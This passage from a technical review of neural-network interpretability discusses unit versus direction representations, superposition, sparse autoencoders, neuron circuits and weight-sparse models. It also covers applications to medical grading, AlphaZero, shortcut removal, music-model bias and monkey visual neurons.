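Bau and colleagues found 80 per cent fewer unique detectors in the rotated layer. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further as the rotation grew. In the extended version of the study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both. They also retrained the layers above a rotated layer from scratch. The network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. Rotating the layer therefore made it much harder to label but barely changed its usefulness for classification.

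The extended study also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit for a concept with the best rotated direction. For heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

The experiment shows that this layer's axes are better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions. In a space of 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/16, or 0.06. If a concept's true direction lies exactly halfway between two units, each unit has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, so both would easily beat random directions although neither matches the concept's direction. Fong and Vedaldi's weighted sums did at least as well as the best single channel for three quarters of the concepts in AlexNet's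 fifth layer, which suggests that such cases are common.

The findings in *Feature Visualization* fall between those of the two studies. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units. The article gives no rates, and its authors picked the random directions they showed for being interpretable. They also added a unit for "black and white" to a unit for mosaics, and the combined direction produced a black-and-white mosaic. Sums of units can therefore be meaningful, but the researchers wrote that they had almost no idea how to choose such directions in general.

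### Units that mix concepts

Polysemantic units are the main reason to study directions other than single units. A well-known example is the unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The plain search produced only one image, and the diversity term revealed the other subjects. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described a unit in a fully connected layer whose synthesised image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. The search often returned the same hybrid wherever it started, and in such cases restarting it doesn't separate the parts.

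A single label hides this mixture. If network dissection labels the first unit "cat", an analyst who later finds it active on a photograph of a street will look for a cat, when the unit may be responding to a car body. Some apparent mixtures do have a common theme that nobody has labelled, as with the unit for vertical rails, but it is harder to think of one for cats and car bodies.

### Three concepts in two units

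Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a possible cause in small networks where they knew all the concepts. Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three concepts, "cat", "car" and "boat". Two directions at right angles would leave no room for the third. The layer can instead place the three directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a concept by multiplying the activations by its direction:

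| Present in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit changes its value for all three concepts, so no single label fits it. Each concept can still be read along its own direction. When one concept is present, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. If the later layer replaces negative values with zero, this interference disappears and the readings are exact.

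The scheme gives wrong readings when concepts occur together. A cat and a car in the same image halve each other's readings, and all three concepts together cancel out. This matters little if the concepts are rare. If they appear independently, two or more coincide in only 0.03 per cent of images when each appears in 1 per cent, but in half of images when each appears in half.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress artificial concepts into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were often active, the networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. When the concepts were rarely active, the networks stored more concepts than they had dimensions, for example five concepts arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. Networks without the step that sets negative values to zero never stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

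These experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. A polysemantic unit also isn't proof of superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has more neurons than concepts.

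Superposition also makes weights harder to interpret. In the triangle, the connection from "cat" to the reading for "car" has a strength of −0.5, although the link serves no purpose in the network. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining its circuits in general.

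### Why some layers have special axes

To explain the result of the rotation experiment, Elhage and colleagues point to functions that act on each unit separately, such as the one that replaces negative values with zero. If two concepts are stored along the axes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), this function leaves both unchanged. If their directions are turned by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first still passes unchanged, but the second becomes (0.71, 0), which represents 0.5 of each concept. Training can avoid this damage by aligning concepts with the units, even if the network can use any direction.

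A layer without such a function has no preferred axes, because rotating it and undoing the rotation in the next weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In the toy networks, adding the function to the hidden layer made concepts line up with neurons, and many neurons represented just one concept. As concepts became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic. Alignment and superposition can coexist in one layer, which fits a network where most units match concepts better than random directions do and some respond to both cats and cars.

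The same theory also provides the best argument for using directions. A neural network mostly computes weighted sums, so the next layer can read a concept along any direction as easily as along an axis. If there are more concepts than units, most concepts have to lie off the axes, where CAVs can be used to look for them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether directions are the right unit of analysis either. Scaling up the activations in one layer can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so doubling the activation along a direction may change its effect rather than just strengthen it. A direction's label is then reliable only over a certain range of values.

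### Learning a dictionary of directions

No rotation of two axes can match three directions, so an analyst who expects superposition needs a list of directions longer than the number of units. A sparse autoencoder learns such a list from unlabelled activations. The encoder converts a layer's activations h into feature values z, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

z = TopK(W₁(h − b)), ĥ = W₂z + b.

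TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offset b to make ĥ as close to h as possible over many inputs. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction in the input.

In the triangle example, a dictionary with three features, b = 0 and k = 1 could use the three concept directions. For a car, at (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5 and keeps only the 1, and the decoder returns exactly (−0.5, 0.87). As with CRAFT, nobody has to name "car" in advance, but someone still has to interpret the feature.

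*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared features with raw neurons in blind ratings, using 640 displays per layer. The authors rated each display as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, and 16 people from outside the field took part in a similar study. Both groups rated features clearly higher than neurons in every layer.

The paper then selected the neurons or features that matter most for a prediction and measured how much of the original class score remained when only those were kept. With the best selection method for each, averaged over selection sizes, features preserved 94 per cent of the score and neurons 61 per cent in a vision transformer trained on labels. For features and neurons respectively, the figures were 85 and 43 per cent in DINOv2, and 82 and 32 per cent in CLIP.

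These large gains are stronger evidence than the ratings because they measure an effect on the output. But the paper studied the residual stream, the running sum to which each part of a transformer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream as an example of a representation without special axes. In such a representation there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to match a concept, so dictionaries are especially useful and can outperform neurons especially easily.

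### Where dictionaries fall short

The training objective of a sparse dictionary rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, so the features may not match human concepts. Suppose dogs lie along (1, 0) and poodles have an additional component (0, 1), so a photograph of a poodle lies at (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two active features to represent the poodle. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) needs only one, so it is sparser, but its "dog" feature responds to every dog except poodles. Researchers call this absorption. In the related problem of splitting, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features.

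Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, list splitting and mixing among the known weaknesses, and add that features may change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. They treat features only as candidates. To decide whether a feature exists at another stage of training, they apply the original autoencoder at that stage and check whether a newly trained one finds a feature that responds to the same images. Some of their features have no obvious meaning to people.

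Dictionaries also lost several practical comparisons in 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues and the AxBench team found that methods that learn from labels often did better, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that poor descriptions caused part of the gap in steering.

Methods that use labels also have an advantage, because the labels specify which concept to look for. An analyst who has examples of a known concept and wants to detect it should probably learn a direction from them. The case for a dictionary is strongest when nobody knows which concepts to test. Doing worse than labelled methods on known concepts doesn't refute that case, but it removes the reason to expect a dictionary to contain the network's true concepts.

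### Neurons in language models reconsidered

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because they studied the wrong activations. In each layer of a transformer, a block called an MLP computes neuron activations with a function that acts on each neuron separately. A second set of weights then mixes these activations, and the result is added to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons of neurons with dictionaries used the mixed outputs. Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, where the neuron axes should be special because the function acts on each one separately.

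They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". The measure m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. For a circuit, a small set of neurons or features that may explain the behaviour, they calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

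They used mean ablation. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated only the circuit, which should bring the score close to 0.

Circuits made of neuron activations before mixing were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of mixed outputs. Dictionary features still did slightly better at first, but the difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution more accurately. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons then gave almost perfect results.

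The researchers also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. Intervening on the group for the general idea of a state did not change the top answer.

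This is the best current case for using single units in a language model. Neurons are already part of the network, so finding them requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with a clean meaning seem rare in large language models. That can still be true when a few neurons determine the output on one task, because each of them may do something unrelated elsewhere. The 23 neurons described are also a selection, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

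### Training networks to have readable units

A more drastic option is to train the network so that its units are easier to interpret. This is no longer a post-model method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code, with all but the largest weights set to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

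The smallest circuits found for 20 simple tasks had, on average, about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One circuit determines whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal.

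Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and mislead the model. Long lists did mislead it, and they also misled ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a plausible label.

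Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and some of the neurons had other functions outside the task. Greater sparsity also makes the models less capable. The researchers consider sparse models extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the best models. They have preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one.

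*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work from neurons to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. How easily a unit can be interpreted therefore depends heavily on training, which is consistent with the effect of batch normalisation on the number of detectors in AlexNet.

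### Directions defined by what a model could say

Researchers can also choose directions by their effects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to do this. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here of a model's outputs with respect to its activations. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages, over many contexts, the effect of activations on later outputs, and so identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. TCAV also uses derivatives, but only to test a direction that the analyst has already learned from examples.

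The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Anthropic, which developed the lens and the Claude models, reports that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding reasoning abilities. Most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

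A concept in the J-space is one the model could express, and the blocking experiments suggest that the model often uses such concepts in reasoning. But a concept missing from the J-space may still be present in the layer and affect the output, so an analyst who reads the layer through words could miss it. The patterns in the J-space are smaller in magnitude than other representations. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reduce reconstruction error, and failing to reproduce a large component adds more error than failing to reproduce a small one. It could therefore represent these patterns poorly even when it reconstructs the layer well.

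## Findings from medicine, chess, shortcut audits and neuroscience

Researchers have used concept directions and synthesised images to learn about a particular medical model, game or brain. How much weight a finding deserves depends on how they checked it. Some asked an expert whether the finding made sense, others tested it on new data, and a few intervened and looked for the predicted effect.

### Signs of eye disease

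Diabetic retinopathy is a treatable retinal disease that can threaten sight. Kim and colleagues studied a network that grades it from photographs, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). Doctors grade an eye by looking for signs such as microaneurysms or laser treatment scars, and different signs are prominent at different grades. The researchers learned vectors for such signs and computed their TCAV scores.

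For grade 4, the signs that doctors rely on had high scores and an irrelevant concept had a low one. For grade 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as expected, but so did another type of aneurysm, abbreviated HMA, which is more common at grade 2. The network also often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

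The high TCAV score for HMA does not fully explain the mistake. It means that a small step towards HMA usually raises the network's score for grade 1, which by itself favours the correct grade. The step favours grade 2 only if it raises the score for grade 2 by more. If it always added 1 to the grade 1 score and 3 to the grade 2 score, the TCAV score would be 1 for both grades, and weakening HMA's effect on grade 1 alone would make the mistake more common. Kim and colleagues could have tested whether HMA was responsible by reducing the activations along the HMA vector for the misgraded eyes. They did not report such a test or correct the network, so the evidence is a matching pattern of errors and one expert's opinion.

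### Reading chess concepts and teaching them

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examines whether its network nevertheless contains the concepts that human players use. The researchers trained probes on every layer at successive stages of training. They could reliably reconstruct many of these concepts from the activations, though usually incompletely. They also described the network's evaluation of positions in terms of the concepts and tracked each concept's weight through training. This analysis relates the concepts to the network's output only through observation, not intervention.

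*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studies AlphaZero in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. It uses probes to test whether the network encodes a concept, and board positions to test whether the program can use that concept to win. By the end of training, the program passed the position tests for all the helpful concepts. One was the bridge, a pair of stones with two ways to connect, so that blocking one leaves the other open. The network encoded some relevant information early in training, but the program learned to use bridges only about 60 per cent of the way through.

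The program did worse on concepts that describe what to avoid. Even at the end of training, in 25 per cent of the tests it played moves that could not affect the result. The paper treats this as a weakness, though training that rewards only winning does little to discourage a wasted move if the program wins anyway. The tests record the program's moves without changing its activations, so they show that it can use a concept, but not that it does so through the direction the probe found.

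*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looks for concepts in AlphaZero that people may not have yet. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to help select complex positions, then searched for concept vectors without human labels. They filtered the vectors by testing whether each concept was informative enough to teach to another AI agent, and by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games to check that the concept was new. The teaching test guards against coincidental vectors, since practising on positions that share only a coincidence should not help another player.

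The researchers turned positions that illustrated each concept into puzzles, rather than describing the concepts in words, and gave the puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters. The players did better on the concepts' positions after studying AlphaZero's examples. This is a demanding test on new data, because the players already knew almost everything people know about chess. But four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement could come from practice with this type of puzzle. A comparison with players who studied equally strong moves unrelated to the concepts would separate the effect of practice from the effect of learning the concepts. The improvement also does not show that the players' idea of a concept matches AlphaZero's, because a few puzzles can fit several ideas.

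### Removing shortcuts

A network uses a shortcut when it relies on an incidental cue that usually accompanies the right answer in its training data. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared ways of correcting such networks in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used five image datasets, four of them in both a symmetric and an asymmetric version. Each of these eight versions had only 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the class in 98 per cent of images. In the asymmetric versions, the cue's values were evenly split in one class, while 98 per cent of images in the other class shared the same value.

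Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. One network was trained to recognise breast cancer metastases in tissue images, whose colour depended on the hospital they came from. Colour had the same correlation with cancer in the training and validation images, and the network classified 99 per cent of the validation images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.3 per cent on test images in which every combination of colour and diagnosis was equally common.

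Two of the corrections use a CAV for the cue. The researchers learned it from images of one class, so that the vector would not also represent the difference between the classes. The first method, P-ClArC, gives every image the same value along this vector. If a is an image's activations and z is the average activations of images without the cue, it replaces a with

a′ = a − (v · a − v · z)v.

For the cow classifier with the score 2A + B, z is (4, 0), the activations of a cow on a beach. The table shows the scores after correction with the right grass vector, (0, 1), and with one that tilts towards cows, (0.6, 0.8):

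| Photograph | Original score | After correction with (0, 1) | After correction with (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a meadow | 11 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Cow on a beach | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Empty meadow | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

The right vector removes the effect of grass completely. The tilted one also removes information about cows, and the scores for a cow on a meadow and for an empty beach end up close together.

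The second method, RR-ClArC, continues training with an added penalty, λS², where S is the sensitivity used to calculate the TCAV score. This trains the network to respond less to the cue. The penalty can apply to only some classes, which is useful if the cue is legitimate evidence for others.

Delzer and Bender compared these with two simpler methods that do not use concept vectors. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. Group DRO retrains the whole network, with more weight on the combinations it gets wrong most. They also included CFKD, which makes small, realistic changes to an image until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class is unchanged, CFKD adds the changed image to the training data with its original label.

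The table shows accuracy on test images, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, for the symmetric versions and for the ovarian follicle dataset, which had only one version. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | Cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
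| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Metastases | Colour from the hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Maturity of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Over all nine versions, RR-ClArC averaged 78.9 per cent, P-ClArC 75.2, Group DRO 71.3 and DFR 68.8, compared with 64.7 without correction. CFKD had the highest average, 84.1 per cent, but its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert. RR-ClArC beat both simpler methods on seven of the nine versions. It did not help on the asymmetric version of the metastasis task, where DFR raised accuracy from 75.4 to 81.8 per cent.

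The follicle dataset is the only one whose correlation the researchers did not alter, and DFR did better than both CAV methods on it. DFR had 93 images for each combination on this dataset, compared with 8 on the others. It was also at a disadvantage on every dataset because it reused training images, which the network had often memorised, whereas its developers recommend retraining on images the network has not seen. The results therefore favour CAV-based correction when examples that break the correlation are very scarce, but provide less evidence about its value when such examples are more common.

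Testing on balanced images is a much stronger check than an expert's approval, but it does not show how much the vector itself contributed. This is because both CAV methods also involved further training, and the researchers chose the settings that worked best on average across the same four combinations in the validation images.

All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by which parts of them influence the network's output. SpRAy was consistently accurate only for the squares and gave no usable labels for four of the nine versions. In the metastasis data, it picked up a black bar across some images instead of the difference in colour. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, below that of the uncorrected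 network. On the symmetric squares, where the labels were almost perfect, its accuracy rose from 79.6 to 86.8 per cent. These swings suggest that the method is unstable, or that two validation images for each rare combination are too few to choose settings reliably.

### Singers and musical genres

In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) used concept vectors to look for bias in four models that convert music into embeddings for tasks such as tagging and search. They used more than 22,000 tracks with information about the singer's gender and language. To learn a vector for female vocals, for example, they chose equal numbers of tracks with and without a female singer within each genre, so that genre would not influence the vector.

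These models don't output a genre score, so Gebhardt and colleagues had no gradient to calculate. They replaced the TCAV score with the share of a genre's tracks on the positive side of the classifier's boundary. In a model called MERT, this share for female vocals was well below 0.5 in metal, rock and hip-hop, and above 0.5 in electronic music, R&B and soul. The most extreme scores came from MuQ-MuLan, which was trained on music paired with text. Gebhardt and colleagues suggest that the text strengthened cultural associations between gender and genre.

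The adapted score measures something different from the original. If half the tracks in a genre have female singers, a vector that classifies every singer correctly scores exactly 0.5. A vector that recognises all 50 men but mistakes 30 of the 50 women for men scores 0.2. The score can therefore differ from 0.5 by at most the vector's error rate in that genre. This matters when comparing the models, because MuQ-MuLan was also the only one whose vectors for female vocals had an average accuracy of no more than 80 per cent. For Portuguese, the vectors from the speech-recognition model Whisper were almost always right, so their scores had to stay close to 0.5. The audit shows that genre affects how the vectors classify singers, but it does not measure whether a recommendation or search system treats those singers differently.

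Gebhardt and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the known attributes does not rule out entanglement with unknown ones. For example, jazz led by women might differ from jazz led by men in timbre or arrangement, and a vector for female vocals could capture that difference too.

They also tried a correction. They ranked hip-hop tracks, half of them by women, along a hip-hop vector from MuQ-MuLan and found that men dominated the top half. They then mixed in the vector for female vocals:

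v = (1 − λ)v_hip-hop + λv_female.

The share of men in the top half fell almost linearly as λ increased. Many of the tracks labelled as male that still ranked highly had female singers, which supports the vector's accuracy. But with λ = 1 the ranking depends only on the vector for female vocals, so any vector that detects them would reduce the share of men. The experiment changed the ranking rule without changing the model. Because all the tracks were hip-hop, it did not test whether the mixed vector could still tell hip-hop from other genres.

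### Driving and describing monkey neurons

Neuroscientists have also applied activation maximisation to living brains. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network as a model of the monkey's visual system. They synthesised images designed to excite chosen recording sites in V4, an area midway through that system, and showed the images to macaques.

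The images drove the targeted sites beyond their natural levels of activity, a goal that Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, had called "stretching". The method also gave some independent control over sites that respond to the same part of the visual field. Bashivan and colleagues describe this control as unprecedented but not yet perfect. The result is strong evidence for the model because its predictions held in living cells for images unlike those the animals normally see. It does not provide a verbal description of what a site responds to, or show whether the monkey's behaviour depends on that site.

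Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, wrote descriptions for 205 neurons in V4 and 438 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They worked with digital twins, networks that learn to predict each neuron's responses from recordings. They used each neuron's twin to find the 15 most exciting of 1.2 million photographs and, if the neuron's baseline activity was high enough, the 15 most suppressive. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, captioned the photographs and summarised what each set had in common. An image generator then produced pictures from the summary, and a search adjusted their position, size and rotation to suit the neuron. A description passed if the best picture took the twin's predicted response past a chosen percentile of its responses to photographs.

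| Area and aim | Threshold | Neurons that passed | Neurons that passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excite | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, excite | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, excite | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, excite | Above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, suppress | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
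| V1, suppress | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The procedure was given no information about V1, but it described V1 neurons in terms of edges, their orientation and the fineness of patterns. Decades of experiments had already established these properties, which makes the comparison a useful check on the descriptions. In V4, the descriptions combined shape, colour and texture. One neuron, for example, responded to a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

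Random photographs may have been too easy a comparison. One photograph in 20 exceeds the 95th percentile, so the best of ten would exceed it 40 per cent of the time even without adjustment. The low rates in the last column suggest that the random photographs were not judged by the best of several, whereas the generated pictures were judged by their best result. Results at the 99th percentile are more convincing, because the best of ten random photographs would exceed it only about 10 per cent of the time.

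The high success rates apply only to neurons that the twins predicted well, which were 84 per cent of those recorded in V1 and 52 per cent in V4. Like other scores based on generated pictures, the test cannot detect a description that is too narrow. For example, the description "eye" would pass for a neuron that responds to all round, glossy objects. Lad and colleagues add that the language model, the image generator and the V4 twin had all learned from similar photographs, so some of their agreement may come from this shared training rather than from how the neuron behaves.

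The descriptions have so far passed tests only on the digital twins. Lad and colleagues call tests on living neurons an essential next step, and the earlier work with synthesised images shows that such experiments are possible. Experimenters could show a monkey pictures that fit a neuron's description and others that fit only a broader one. If the neuron responded as strongly to glossy marbles as to eyes, the description "eye" would be too narrow.
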